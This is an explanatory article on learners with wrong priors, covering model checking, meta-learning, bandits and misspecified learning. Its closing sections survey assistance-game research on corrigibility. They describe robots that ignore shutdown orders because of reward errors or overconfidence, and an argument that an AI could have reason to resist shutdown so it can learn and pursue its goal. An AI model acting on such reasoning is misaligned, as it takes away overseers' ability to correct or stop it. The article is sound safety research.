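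A person can also test whether a model fits without naming an alternative. In *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980), the statistician George Box described scientific learning as repeated estimation and criticism. Estimation uses the model's posterior, while criticism tests the model's fit using its predictive distribution, which gives the probability of each possible dataset before anyone sees the data.

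Box (1982) wrote that Bayes' rule completely solves the problem of estimation and can help compare models. Bayes' rule cannot do the most important part of model criticism, because it takes the model as given. *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism* (Bailey and Box, 1980) concludes that scientists should use the posterior only after a predictive check has failed to discredit the model.

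*Checking for Prior-Data Conflict* (Evans and Moshonov, 2006) distinguishes two ways a Bayesian model can fail. In the first, the data are surprising under every parameter value, so the model itself is wrong and more data won't fix it. In the second, called a prior-data conflict, some parameter values fit the data well but the prior gives them little probability. More data can overcome this kind of failure.

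Their example uses a Beta(5, 20) prior, under which a coin's mean probability of landing heads is 20%. If ten flips give nine heads, the check adds up the prior predictive probabilities of all results no more probable than this one, which are nine heads and ten heads. The total is 0.000117, or about one in 8,500, so the prior conflicts with the data. With one head in ten flips, the total is 0.74 and there is no sign of conflict. The posterior after nine heads does not show this conflict. Its mean is 0.40 and its standard deviation is 0.08, although the coin in the example lands heads 90% of the time.

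Under a uniform prior over biases, this check can never find a conflict, because every number of heads is equally probable in advance. Ten strictly alternating flips therefore pass it, but they would fail a check on the order of the flips. Under any fixed bias, all 252 arrangements of five heads and five tails are equally probable, and only two alternate strictly, so the chance of strict alternation given five heads is 0.008. This figure is the same for every prior over biases. Evans and Moshonov prove the general result that once the sufficient statistic is known, the distribution of the remaining data does not depend on the prior. Here the number of heads tests the prior, and their order tests the assumption of a fixed bias. In meta-learning terms, a low-prior coin would fail the first check and an off-support coin would fail the second.

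Gelman and Shalizi recommend simulating new datasets from the fitted model and comparing them with the real one. They used this method in a study of income and voting in the United States. In their first model, income had the same effect on voting in every state. They changed the model because graphs showed that it fitted badly, without ever calculating the probability that either model was true. When they let the effect vary by state, they found a wider gap between rich and poor voters in poor states than in rich ones.

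Statisticians disagree about how well these posterior-based checks detect problems, since the model has already adapted to the data. With enough data, every simplified model fails some check, so Gelman and Shalizi advise looking for failures that would affect the conclusions of interest. Somebody must also choose what to check, because counting heads, for example, would not reveal anything unusual about the alternating coin.

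Researchers could apply the same method to a frozen network by sampling many sequences from its forecasts and comparing them with the real context. *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* (2025) uses neural networks in conflict checks for models whose likelihood is too hard to calculate.

A failed check doesn't supply a better hypothesis. One possible response, described in *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019), is to prepare a hierarchy of priors before seeing the data and move up it until the conflict disappears. This works only if the designer has included a suitable prior in the hierarchy.

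### Reacting to failures without finding the rule

*When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether learners turn failed predictions into a better hypothesis. This is a different team from the one that measured how firmly language models hold beliefs about coins. The task has 16 numbered positions, each labeled 0 or 1. Under a threshold rule, every position from some number upward has label 1 and the rest have label 0. Under an interval rule, only the positions between two limits have label 1. The learner sees up to 40 positions and their labels, with repeats, and each observed label has an 8% chance of being wrong.

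Suppose the true interval runs from 4 to 12, but the learner considers only thresholds. A threshold at 4 fits except at positions 13 to 16, where it predicts 1 and the learner keeps seeing 0. The learner could treat each of these labels as an error or a separate exception. The interval explains them all and also predicts the labels at any of these positions the learner has not yet seen.

Episodes can also contain other kinds of anomaly. In training, 40% of episodes followed a threshold with only random errors, 20% followed a threshold with one or two lasting exceptions added, 15% followed a threshold that moved partway through, and 25% followed an interval.

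Li and colleagues include a catch-all with an explicit likelihood, which predicts the label at each position from the labels already seen there. If the learner sees every position once and one label breaks the threshold rule, the best threshold is about 1,500 times as probable as the catch-all, which gave each of the 15 ordinary labels a probability of only 1/2. The odd label must recur four more times before the catch-all leads. A wide lead is reliable evidence of a problem, because if a threshold rule is correct, the chance that the catch-all ever leads by 100 to one is at most 1%. But the catch-all gives even odds at any position the learner has not seen, so it can reveal a problem without finding the interval.

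To measure whether a learner uses the interval, the team built pairs of histories that fit every threshold equally well and contain the same number of anomalous positions. In one history, a single interval explains all the anomalies, and in the other, no interval does. After each history, the learner predicts the label at an unseen position where the interval and the threshold disagree. The measure κ is the difference in log-odds between its two predictions, divided by the same difference for an exact Bayesian predictor with the training prior. It is 1 if the learner responds as strongly as the exact predictor, and 0 if the arrangement of the anomalies does not change its prediction.

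Small transformers trained on the task behaved almost exactly as the Bayesian account predicts. When a quarter of their training episodes followed intervals, κ was about 0.98. When only 2% did, κ was 0.33 with one anomalous position and 0.95 with four, close to the values for an exact predictor with the same low prior. A transformer trained without intervals had a κ of 0, as the fixed-support argument predicts. Its predictions still changed in response to the anomalies, but as if the threshold had moved.

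The team also tested 14 versions of language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from different stages of training in the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 families. With three anomalous positions, κ ranged from 0.09 to 0.43 for these models, but was above 0.80 for every Bayes predictor that gave intervals a prior of at least 0.005. No model's results followed the pattern of a Bayes predictor with any prior, so a low prior on intervals cannot explain the weak response.

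The language models' predictions changed after the anomalies, but the models did not use the interval rule that explains those anomalies. A predictor that has inferred an interval changes its forecasts sharply at the interval's upper end and leaves those well below it unchanged. The language models showed no sharp change at the upper end, and they also shifted their forecasts well below it, where the interval and threshold rules agree. This held even when the prompt began with eight complete example episodes drawn from the same mixture of episode types.

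The result doesn't rule out every Bayesian explanation. The reference predictors differ only in how much prior probability they give to intervals, while a language model may assign probability to many other patterns. A Bayesian learner that favoured some of those patterns could also have a low κ. The models are small by 2026 standards, and Li and colleagues didn't measure κ in the largest ones.

### When is a richer hypothesis worth its cost?

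A learner may have good reason to keep using a simple set of hypotheses, because considering more of them takes computation. Li and colleagues therefore let some learners accept a small penalty to "patch" a single position by learning its label separately, or a larger penalty to "expand" by switching to an exact predictor that included intervals. The learners could also wait or carry on unchanged.

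Expanding beats patching when

n × g × H > price of expanding − price of patching.

Here n is the number of positions that the interval predicts and no patch covers, g is the average log-loss per step that each would otherwise cause, and H is the number of steps left. With two anomalous positions, the left side is about 0.20 nats per remaining step (a nat is 1.44 bits), so with 20 steps left, expanding is worth up to 4 nats more than patching. With five anomalous positions, it is worth up to about 11 nats more. An interval can become more probable than an exception after a single repeated anomaly, so a learner may correctly believe in the richer rule long before using it is worthwhile.

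Small transformers learned to make this choice well from their scores alone. They lost about 0.09 nats per episode compared with a near-optimal policy, while a rule that expanded at a fixed level of evidence lost 1.19. A frozen network can therefore learn when to expand beyond its current hypotheses. But the designers had already written the richer predictor, and expanding only switched it on, so the system still could not use a rule that nobody had supplied.

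The language models made this choice badly. When expanding was best, their label predictions had moved towards the interval rule in 53% to 65% of cases, yet ten of the 13 versions tested never chose to expand. When the prompt stated how much they would gain by expanding, most responded to the gain but ignored the price. Three models that could reason at length before answering weighed the two in about the right proportion. When the models had only the history to work from, only Qwen 3 8B finished its reasoning within the limit, and it still failed to estimate the gain.

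### Changing the weights

The remaining option is to let the weights change after deployment. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, argue that the Bayesian account implies limits on prompting that only weight changes can overcome. For example, suppose a network was trained on coins with uniformly distributed biases, and a user wants it to expect a coin that lands heads either 20% or 60% of the time, with equal probability. Any flips in the prompt give a posterior over the coin's bias θ proportional to θ^heads × (1 − θ)^tails, which never has two peaks. No sequence of flips can therefore produce the expectation the user wants, but further training on an equal mix of 20% and 60% coins could.

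Changing a learner's weights can change its prior greatly. Li and colleagues took transformers that had learned the interval task and trained them for 20,000 more steps without any interval episodes. The prior for intervals implied by their predictions fell from one in four to about one in 25 million. Training them on the original data again restored it within 200 to 600 steps. The networks' activations still contained most of the information about whether an interval fitted the data, which may explain the fast recovery. A network that had never learned about intervals might need much longer.

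In the same experiment, the implied prior on the interval rule fell to one in 25 million, even though the additional training episodes only omitted the rule and never contradicted it. By the rule of thumb for low priors, this fall adds about 23 bits to the evidence needed to recognise an interval. A learner that keeps training on its own recent observations could likewise lose its ability to recognise any task that hasn't come up lately. The loss depends on the amount of training. When the team gave two larger language models a much shorter round of training without intervals, the implied prior only halved.

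The training objective can also distort the forecasts. When Li and colleagues rewarded the small transformers for the probability they gave to the correct label, instead of using log-loss, the log-odds of their forecasts grew eight to ten times larger. An eightfold increase turns a forecast of 60% into one of 96%. The prior for intervals did not change, so the networks became overconfident without learning anything new about the tasks.

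A new task may also provide too few observations for training. An in-context learner can use a single observation immediately, while gradient descent usually needs many examples and a rule for deciding when to stop. Fine-tuning can fail outright, as it did when Mistral produced no valid transaction records after training on half the real data. Each update changes the network that researchers tested before deployment, so they would have to measure its prior again.

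Even with unlimited training, a network can learn only what its architecture can represent. A GRU, for example, could never acquire a counter.

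## What changes when the learner's actions decide what it observes?

In most of the examples so far, the learner's actions didn't affect what it observed. When a learner sees only the results of the actions it chooses, a wrong prior can also keep it from collecting the evidence that would correct that prior. The delay in the rule of thumb for low priors depends on the KL divergence per observation, which varies with the action. If the learner keeps choosing an action whose results have the same distribution under the true task and the task its prior favors, the divergence is zero and the delay is infinite, even if the true task is inside the prior's support.

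### The lever that nobody pulls

Suppose a learner gets 20 pulls on a machine with two levers. Lever A always pays 50 cents. Lever B either pays $1 every time or never pays anything, and it paid on only one training machine in 100. A single pull of B would show whether it pays. If it doesn't, that pull costs the learner 50 cents. If it does, the learner gains an extra 50 cents on each of its 20 pulls. The expected gain from trying B is 0.01 × $10 − 0.99 × $0.50, a loss of about 40 cents, so a learner that maximises its expected payoff never pulls B.

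This is the right policy for the training machines. But suppose the learner moves to a casino where B pays on half the machines. It still earns $10 per machine, while a learner with the correct prior would try B first and earn $14.75 on average. A record of a thousand earlier games would not help, because it would contain only 50-cent payments from A. If the learner could watch somebody else pull B, it would find out after one observation whether B pays on that machine.

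A longer game makes trying B more worthwhile. With H pulls, B is worth trying if its prior probability of paying is above 1/(H + 1), so a learner with a prior of one in 100 needs at least 100 pulls. But if the learner values each pull 5% less than the one before, even an endless game is worth only 20 full pulls, and the learner never tries B.

Economists found this problem while studying prices. A seller who doesn't know how many customers will buy at each price is like a gambler with one lever per price. Rothschild (1974) showed in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* that even a seller who follows the optimal policy may never learn the true demand, as Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) recount in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*. Later work calls this incomplete learning.

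Bad luck can cause incomplete learning even when the prior is correct. Suppose B pays $1 on either 80% or 30% of pulls, with equal probability, and the learner looks only one pull ahead. It tries B because it expects 55 cents. If the first pull pays nothing, the expected payment drops to 41 cents and the learner returns to A permanently. When B actually pays on 80% of pulls, the learner still abandons it at some point in about 31% of games, including the 20% in which the first pull pays nothing.

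Learning can also stop when the learner settles on a compromise between two hypotheses. In an example from Harrison and colleagues, the chance of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. At a price of 1, both formulas give 50%. A seller who gives the second formula a probability of two-thirds, and wants the most revenue from the next customer, will charge exactly 1. The customer's decision then provides no evidence for either formula, so the seller's belief and price never change. The best price is about 0.78 under the first formula and 1.33 under the second, so the seller indefinitely loses 8% or 6% of the possible revenue, respectively. Harrison and colleagues prove that a seller who stays far enough from such uninformative prices finds the right formula exponentially fast.

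Meta-trained agents probably learn these habits too. In Mikulik and colleagues' bandit tasks, trained networks earned almost exactly as much as Bayes-optimal agents, so a network trained on the two-lever machines should learn to leave B alone. It would also be badly prepared for the results if it did pull B, because an agent that learns by acting trains on the observations its own actions produce. Once it has given up on B, it gets almost no further practice in responding to B's payments.

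### How much reward can a wrong prior cost?

For a learner that only predicts, Hutter's bound limits the total extra loss from a low prior to log(1/prior). No such limit holds for rewards, because a learner at the two-lever machine can keep losing for as long as it plays. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) proves a different kind of bound, which depends on how far the learner's prior is from the true distribution of tasks. The measure is the total-variation distance ε, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of tasks. For the learner in the new casino, ε is 0.50 − 0.01, or 0.49.

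Their main result concerns Thompson sampling, a popular method that draws one task at random from the posterior before each step and takes the action that would be best for that task. If average rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, then over H steps the expected total reward with the wrong prior differs from the total with the right prior by at most

2H²ε.

One factor of H appears because the two versions of the learner have a small chance of choosing differently at each step, so the probability that their histories diverge is at most 2Hε. The other appears because, after the histories diverge, the two versions can differ by up to 1 on each of the H steps.

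With 10 steps and ε = 0.001, the learner loses at most 0.2 out of a possible 10. With ε = 0.05, the bound is 10, the maximum possible loss, so it is uninformative. For H steps, the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2H). For 20 steps, that threshold is 0.025, far below the ε of 0.49 in the casino example. If the learner's prior and the true distribution have no tasks in common, ε is 1 and the bound is uninformative for any number of steps.

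The distance does not depend on how similar two tasks are. If the learner is certain that a lever gives a reward 60% of the time and the true rate is 61%, ε is also 1, although the mistake may barely reduce the learner's reward. The bound also applies only to the average over tasks. If episodes last 10 steps and a task occurs in one episode out of a thousand, a learner could lose all its reward on that task and its average reward would fall by only 0.01.

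Simchowitz and colleagues show that the H² is unavoidable for Thompson sampling in the worst case. When there are many more levers than steps and ε is very small, some pairs of priors produce a loss of about H²ε/2. A learner that plans exactly for its own prior has a better guarantee. Changing the distribution of tasks by ε changes any fixed policy's expected total reward by at most Hε. The learner's policy is the best one under its own prior, so under the true distribution it falls short of the best policy by at most 2Hε. This bound is informative whenever ε is below one-half, and it would apply to an agent whose meta-training had made it Bayes-optimal.

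A wrong prior can matter even if it contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives the true task at least a tiny probability. An older argument holds that such a prior hardly matters, because a Bayesian learner should find the truth and act on it given enough time, but the learner may not have enough time. With a prior of one in 100 on B paying, Thompson sampling tries B on 1% of pulls. If B does pay, it will find out eventually, after 100 pulls on average, but in a game of 20 pulls it has only an 18% chance of doing so. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of a news website that can recommend only a few articles before a new visitor leaves. Meta-learned agents typically face many short tasks like this. Rothschild showed that even unlimited time may not be enough for a learner that discounts the future.

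A correct prior isn't enough for good exploration. One of Simchowitz and colleagues' simulations had 16 possible tasks, 20 levers and 10 steps. Four of the levers always gave low rewards, but those rewards could quickly identify the task. Thompson sampling never pulled these levers, even with the correct prior, because they weren't the best choice in any task. A method that looked one step ahead pulled them first and, with the correct prior, collected much more reward than any version of Thompson sampling.

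A learner that can set aside some episodes for exploration can use them to estimate the prior. Simchowitz and colleagues' guarantees for this require a number of episodes that grows with 1/ε², so halving ε takes four times as many. Performance also depends on what the learner estimates. In a simulation with six levers whose payoffs were correlated in groups of three, a learner that estimated only each lever's average payoff soon beat one with a wrong fixed prior, but it levelled off well below a learner that also estimated the correlations. After 5,000 episodes of exploration, the learner that estimated both performed close to one with the correct prior.

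### Wrong beliefs that actions confirm

If the true task lies outside the support, a learner can try every action regularly and still end up with a false belief that its own behaviour keeps confirming. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, describe where such a learner can come to rest. A Berk–Nash equilibrium is a combination of behaviour and belief that meets two conditions:

- The behaviour is the best one given the belief.
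- The belief includes only the allowed tasks that are nearest, in KL divergence, to what the learner observes when it behaves this way.

The nearest wrong answer therefore depends on the learner's actions, and those actions depend on the answer it has reached. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if learners maximise their immediate payoff and their behaviour settles down, it does so at an equilibrium where their actions are optimal given their answer and that answer is the nearest one given their actions.

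One of their examples is an instructor who watches a student perform, praises or criticises the student, and then watches a second performance. The two scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the comments have no effect. But the instructor assumes that, apart from noise, the second score equals the first plus some effect of the comment. This assumption leaves out regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good or bad scores to be followed by more ordinary ones.

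An instructor who honestly criticises every below-average performance will see the criticised students improve by 0.80 on average and the praised students get worse by 0.80. The instructor concludes that criticism works and praise does harm, and starts to criticise some good performances too. Dishonest comments damage the instructor's reputation, which limits how far this goes. If that damage is about 1.8 times the size of the misrepresented score, the instructor settles on criticising every score below 1, which is 84% of students.

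At that point, the criticised students have an average first score of −0.29 and the praised ones 1.53. Both groups average 0 the second time. To the instructor, criticism therefore appears to raise scores by 0.29 and praise to lower them by 1.53, and given those figures, criticising 84% of students is the best policy. Seeing more students only makes the instructor more certain. Unlike the gambler who never pulls lever B, the instructor has plenty of data on both actions, but never considers that the second score might not depend on the first. An instructor who also allowed for that possibility would learn that neither comment has any effect.

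The learner's behaviour may never settle down. *Active learning with a misspecified prior* (Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack, 2017) analyses a learner that considers only two hypotheses, both wrong. In the main example, a seller can charge a low, middle or high price. One hypothesis is that raising the price from the middle would increase profit, and the other is that lowering it would. The table gives the average profit at each price under each hypothesis and in reality, on a scale where both hypotheses predict zero profit at the middle price.

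| | Low price | Middle price | High price |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Raise the price" is right | −3 | 0 | 1 |
| "Lower the price" is right | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Reality | −1.3 | −0.3 | −1.3 |

When the seller charges the high price, the average profit of −1.3 is nearer to −3 than to 1, so the evidence favours lowering the price. At the low price, the evidence favours raising it. The middle price provides no evidence because both hypotheses predict the same profit there.

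An impatient seller who becomes unsure which hypothesis is right will choose the middle price and stay there. A patient seller gives up some profit now to find out which hypothesis is true, and so alternates between high and low prices forever. Neither hypothesis is true, and the middle price is the best of the three, so the patient seller loses 1 unit of profit per period. Fudenberg and colleagues show that when the prior includes the truth, a sufficiently patient learner ends up with the best action, provided that the best action under each hypothesis is informative. Patience therefore protects against incomplete learning, but it can increase the loss from misspecification.

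They also study a choice between a safe option and a risky one. Suppose the safe option pays 3, and the learner believes that the risky one pays either 0 or 10 on average, when it really pays 4. The risky option is better, but because 4 is nearer to 0 than to 10, the learner is certain to give it up eventually and then receives no more evidence about it. A later paper, *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2021), shows that only uniform Berk–Nash equilibria, a stricter class, can be long-run outcomes.

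### A prior that rules out nothing and still prevents exploration

Even a universal prior, which covers everything a computer could simulate, does not solve these problems. AIXI is a theoretical agent that uses such a prior over environments and chooses the actions with the highest expected future reward. Each programming language defines a different universal prior. For prediction, changing the language changes the bound on the number of errors only by a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that there is no comparable guarantee for an agent that acts.

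Their proof constructs a "dogmatic prior" from any universal prior and any policy that a computer could carry out, however poor. It defines an environment that behaves exactly as the universal prior predicts as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. The dogmatic prior mixes this punishing environment with the universal prior, giving the punishing environment, say, 100 times as much weight. Every environment that had positive probability under the universal prior still has it.

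While the agent follows the policy, the punishing environment and the original prior make identical predictions, so nothing it observes ever changes its 99% belief in punishment. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent expects at most about 0.01 from any deviation. It therefore never deviates as long as it expects an average reward above 0.01 from the policy, even if another action would bring a reward of 1 at every step.

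Such an agent can get stuck on any lever that has a nonzero expected payoff. In a game that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly guessed bit, it will get only every third bit right if the policy does, although random guessing would get half of them right. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns the value of the actions it takes, though generally not of those it doesn't. Its predictions about its own rewards are therefore accurate in the long run, and a researcher who checked only those predictions would find nothing wrong. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the proof to classes of environments that don't include the Bayesian mixture itself, by pairing each environment with a punishing copy.

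The construction is adversarial, and Leike and Hutter regard such priors as unnatural, but they say nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. A meta-trained agent could acquire a similar prior from ordinary training. If any departure from a standard procedure ended all reward in almost every training environment, the agent would be right to follow the procedure there. But it would also follow the procedure in a new environment, and so would never discover that departures there were penalized less.

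Not every agent is vulnerable. An agent that cares only about its next reward can't be deterred by later punishment. And in environments where no mistake is permanent, an agent whose planning horizon grows without limit learns to act optimally. Otherwise, designers can make the agent explore more than it calculates is best. Leike and Hutter warn that this can require the agent to take actions it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. If the danger is real, those actions may destroy the agent.

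### Choosing what to measure

Some learners act only to gain information, like a scientist choosing the next experiment. A standard method is to choose the measurement with the highest expected information gain, which the learner calculates from its own prior. Sloman, Bharti and Kaski (2023), in *Bayesian Active Meta-Learning under Prior Misspecification*, show that when this prior is wrong, the actual gain can be negative, meaning that the measurement leaves the learner less confident of the truth on average.

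They consider a learner that wants to know something that stays the same across tasks, when each task also has features of its own. For example, an inspector wants to know whether a lake is polluted, starts from even odds, and uses a different test kit on each visit. A correctly labelled kit gives the right result 80% of the time, but some kits have their labels swapped, so that "clean" means "polluted" and vice versa. The inspector believes that 10% of kits have this fault, but 90% do. The inspector therefore expects to gain 0.17 bits of information about the lake from the first test, but on average the test lowers the log-probability the inspector assigns to the truth by 0.55 bits.

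The inspector could instead test the kit on water known to be clean. This would show whether the kit's labels were swapped but give no information about the lake, and the inspector would have a new kit on the next visit. Sloman and colleagues call this choice the meta-learning dilemma.

The algorithm computes the standard deviation of the information gain under the learner's own prior and subtracts a multiple of it from the expected gain as a safety margin. If the result is negative for the most promising measurement, the learner studies the current task first. In simulations with a wrong prior about the task-specific feature, the first measurement lowered, on average, the probability that the standard method assigned to the true answer. Some versions of the new algorithm avoided this, but the standard method did better than all of them when the prior was correct. The safety margin also had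 to shrink as data accumulated, because with a fixed margin the learner kept studying the current task and never returned to the question it was supposed to answer.

The algorithm can help only with mistakes that the learner can discover under its prior. An inspector who gave swapped labels zero probability would expect to learn nothing from testing a kit on clean water. If somebody else ran that test, the inspector, updating by Bayes' rule, would attribute each wrong result to ordinary error.

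## What if the hidden task is what a person wants?

For an assistant, the hidden task may be a person's goal. People can rarely specify their goals fully, so some researchers propose that an assistant should start out uncertain about them and learn them from what the person does. They model this as an assistance game, in which the person and the assistant share a reward but only the person knows what it depends on. Most of the theory is about hand-built agents, for which researchers write the candidate goals and decision rules.

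### Why uncertainty gives a reason to accept correction

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot with three options. It can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for a person to either let it proceed or switch it off. The plan is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0. The robot's objective is to maximise U, but it is uncertain of U's value.

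A rational person will stop the plan only if U is negative, so waiting removes the bad outcomes and keeps the good ones. If the plan looks good on average, waiting is better than acting at once by

P(U < 0) × average loss when U < 0.

The robot expects to benefit from letting the person switch it off whenever it assigns some probability to the plan doing harm. It accepts the off switch because the person's decision to press it is evidence about the goal.

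The incentive weakens if the person makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not let the toddler switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch working only if the robot is uncertain. Even a rational person may lack information that the robot has. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the person knows which operating system is running, and the assistant knows which one its code suits. The assistant's best policy is then sometimes to act without asking.

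### Too sure to ask

Suppose an assistant considers only two possible goals, but the person wants something else. As with the fair coin and the two wrong biases, the assistant can still become nearly certain of one of them, say 99.6% sure.

If acting on the wrong goal carries a penalty of 10, the assistant expects to lose 0.004 × 10, or 0.04, by acting without asking, so asking is worth about 0.04 to it. In the off-switch game, asking carries no penalty, so the assistant would still ask. If asking carries a penalty of 0.1, perhaps because it takes up the person's time, the assistant will not ask, and would have stopped asking once it was more than 99% sure. But both goals are wrong, so acting is certain to incur the penalty of 10. If the person would have stopped the plan, asking was worth 10, about 250 times the assistant's estimate.

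The person's mistakes can also lead the assistant to act without asking, even when asking carries no penalty. Suppose acting on the right goal gains 1, and the person wrongly stops one good plan in 20. The assistant calculates that waiting would lose about 0.05 on average and prevent an average loss of 0.04, so it acts at once.

An assistant can be hard to correct even when it is much less confident than this, if the person's actions are ambiguous. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks. Two blocks are already in place, and the person wants one of two shapes. The first shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the second needs one at the side and one on top.

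A person who wants the first shape has to place a block at the side, but a person who wants the second can start at the side or on top. A robot that assumes the person is simply building therefore treats a side block as twice as likely if the person wants the first shape. If the robot starts out 70% sure of the second shape, a side block only lowers this to 54%, so it adds a block on top and completes the second shape. If the person starts on top, the robot adds a side block, which also completes the second shape. A person who wants the first shape cannot get it in that round if the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the second.

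Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this with a robot that assumes the person chooses actions partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the second shape would have placed a block on top to make that clear, so a side block signals the first shape. This works however low the robot's initial probability for the first shape is, as long as it isn't zero. But if the person wanted a third shape, a single block would make this robot certain of a wrong one.

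### When the robot's model leaves out something that matters

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that learns a person's goal from orders. In the simulations, the person orders one of ten actions at each step, and the robot decides whether to obey. Each action has ten features, and the goal is a set of weights for how much each feature matters. The person sometimes orders the wrong action, mostly when it is nearly as good as the right one. The robot estimates the weights from all the orders so far and takes the action that scores best under that estimate.

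If the robot's model is correct, acting on the average of its posterior earns at least as much as always obeying, because the robot learns to correct the person's mistakes. Milli and colleagues then changed the number of features in the model. With extra features, the robot obeyed more often than it would have with the correct model, and it eventually gained the full advantage over blind obedience. With missing features, it obeyed less often than it should have, because it treated orders that served those features as mistakes, and it sometimes earned less than a robot that always obeyed.

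Their test for a missing feature has the robot estimate the weights from a single order, choosing those that make the order most probable. One order is easy to explain, so the robot will then agree with it unless no weights could make the ordered action the best. For example, suppose a robot compares routes only by length and number of turns, and can choose between 10 metres with one turn, 20 metres with two, and 30 metres with three. The middle route never beats both of the others, whatever the weights. If the person orders it, perhaps because it avoids a sleeping baby, the robot's model is probably missing a feature.

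The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks how many of them it would have followed if each had been the only order it received. If it would have followed far fewer than all ten, it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the original when features were missing, and equally well when none were missing. The test requires an estimate that ignores the prior, because a robot with a strong prior may reject even a first order that its model can explain. Milli and colleagues don't know of a similarly simple test for the Bayes-optimal robot.

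### Errors that no order can correct

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The person knows which value is correct and tells the robot what to do. In one robot out of ten, a programmer's sign error has turned the −50 into +54. The faulty robot expects more than 1 from the risky action in either case, so it takes that action whatever the person says. One game in 20 therefore ends in a loss of 50, more than the person could gain in the other 19 combined.

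Adding a shutdown button doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey it. Carey also considers a robot that its designers have hard-coded to obey the button. This works unless the robot can avoid situations where the person can press it. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when it is working properly. Another option is to give it exactly the reward it would have received by continuing. That works if avoiding the button slightly reduces the robot's reward, but fails if avoiding it increases the reward even slightly.

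Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same problems. In the first game, suppose the reward model is correct but the robot gives the −50 case zero probability. It expects a reward of 2 from the risky action and dismisses an order to take the safe one as a mistake, which Carey's robots assume happens less than 1% of the time. If the robot had given the −50 case a one-in-a-million chance, two such orders would have made it choose the safe action.

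Milli and colleagues' test would also miss some errors. Carey imagines a robot that represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. The person always orders the good one, and the robot predicts every order. When the trial period ends, the robot acts on its own and always performs the bad one. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will then ignore shutdown orders.

### Corrections that make no sense to the robot

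A robot can also allow that none of its candidate goals explains what the person is doing. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* with a robot arm that carried a cup while people pushed the arm to correct its path. Suppose someone pushes the arm away from their body, but the robot's model includes only the cup's angle and its height above the table. If the push also lowers the cup slightly, an ordinary learner concludes that the person wants the cup closer to the table.

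Bobu and colleagues' robot compares the push with the weakest push that would have changed the features it knows about by the same amount. Its confidence that it understands the correction is

number of joints / (2 × (actual strength² − minimum strength²)).

For an arm with seven joints and a minimum strength of 1, in arbitrary units, a push of 1.1 gives a confidence of about 17, and a push of 3 gives about 0.4. The confidence is lower for the harder push because a person who only wanted the cup lower would not have pushed three times as hard as necessary. The robot converts the confidence into a probability that the correction concerns a feature in its model, and updates its goal less when that probability is low.

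Twelve people tried the method on four household tasks. When they corrected something outside the robot's model, its behaviour came significantly closer to what they wanted than it did with ordinary learning. When they corrected a known feature, the two methods did equally well.

The method keeps the robot from drawing the wrong conclusion from a correction, but it doesn't identify the missing goal or make the robot defer. If the robot judges a correction irrelevant, it keeps its previous belief, so a robot that was 99.6% sure of a wrong goal would stay just as sure. Milli and colleagues' robot obeys when it sees signs that a feature is missing, which is safer if the person's orders are sensible.

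The method can also fail to notice that a goal is missing. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), people guided the arm to keep the cup away from their bodies, a goal the robot's model did not include. Some of these movements also kept the cup away from a laptop, a goal the model did include, and after one such movement the robot was highly confident that the person cared about the laptop. Its confidence was lower when it used all 12 people's movements together. Bobu and colleagues warn that a richer set of candidate goals makes missing goals harder to detect, because some wrong goal is more likely to explain any single correction.

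### Would a broader prior restore deference?

Stuart Russell, a co-author of *The Off-Switch Game*, defends the proposal in an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell argues that an AI becomes certain of a very bad goal only if its designers give it a prior that excludes almost everything people might want. With a broad prior, it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. He adds that if the prior excluded the true goal but included one that differed by 0.1%, pursuing the slightly wrong goal would still give people at least 99.9% of the possible benefit.

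This last point assumes that the AI settles on the nearly right goal. Bayesian inference may instead settle on an answer that leads to worse decisions, as in the insurance example.

*Problem of fully updated deference* sets out a different objection from Yudkowsky's side. Suppose an AI still considers two goals equally likely to be the right one. It estimates that achieving the right goal would be worth 100, achieving the wrong one would be worth nothing, and people left to themselves would reach 60. Guessing has an expected value of 50, so the AI would rather let people switch it off than guess. But it could also refuse, learn from people which goal is right and then pursue it, for a value of nearly 100. An AI that foresees this option has a reason to resist shutdown from the start.

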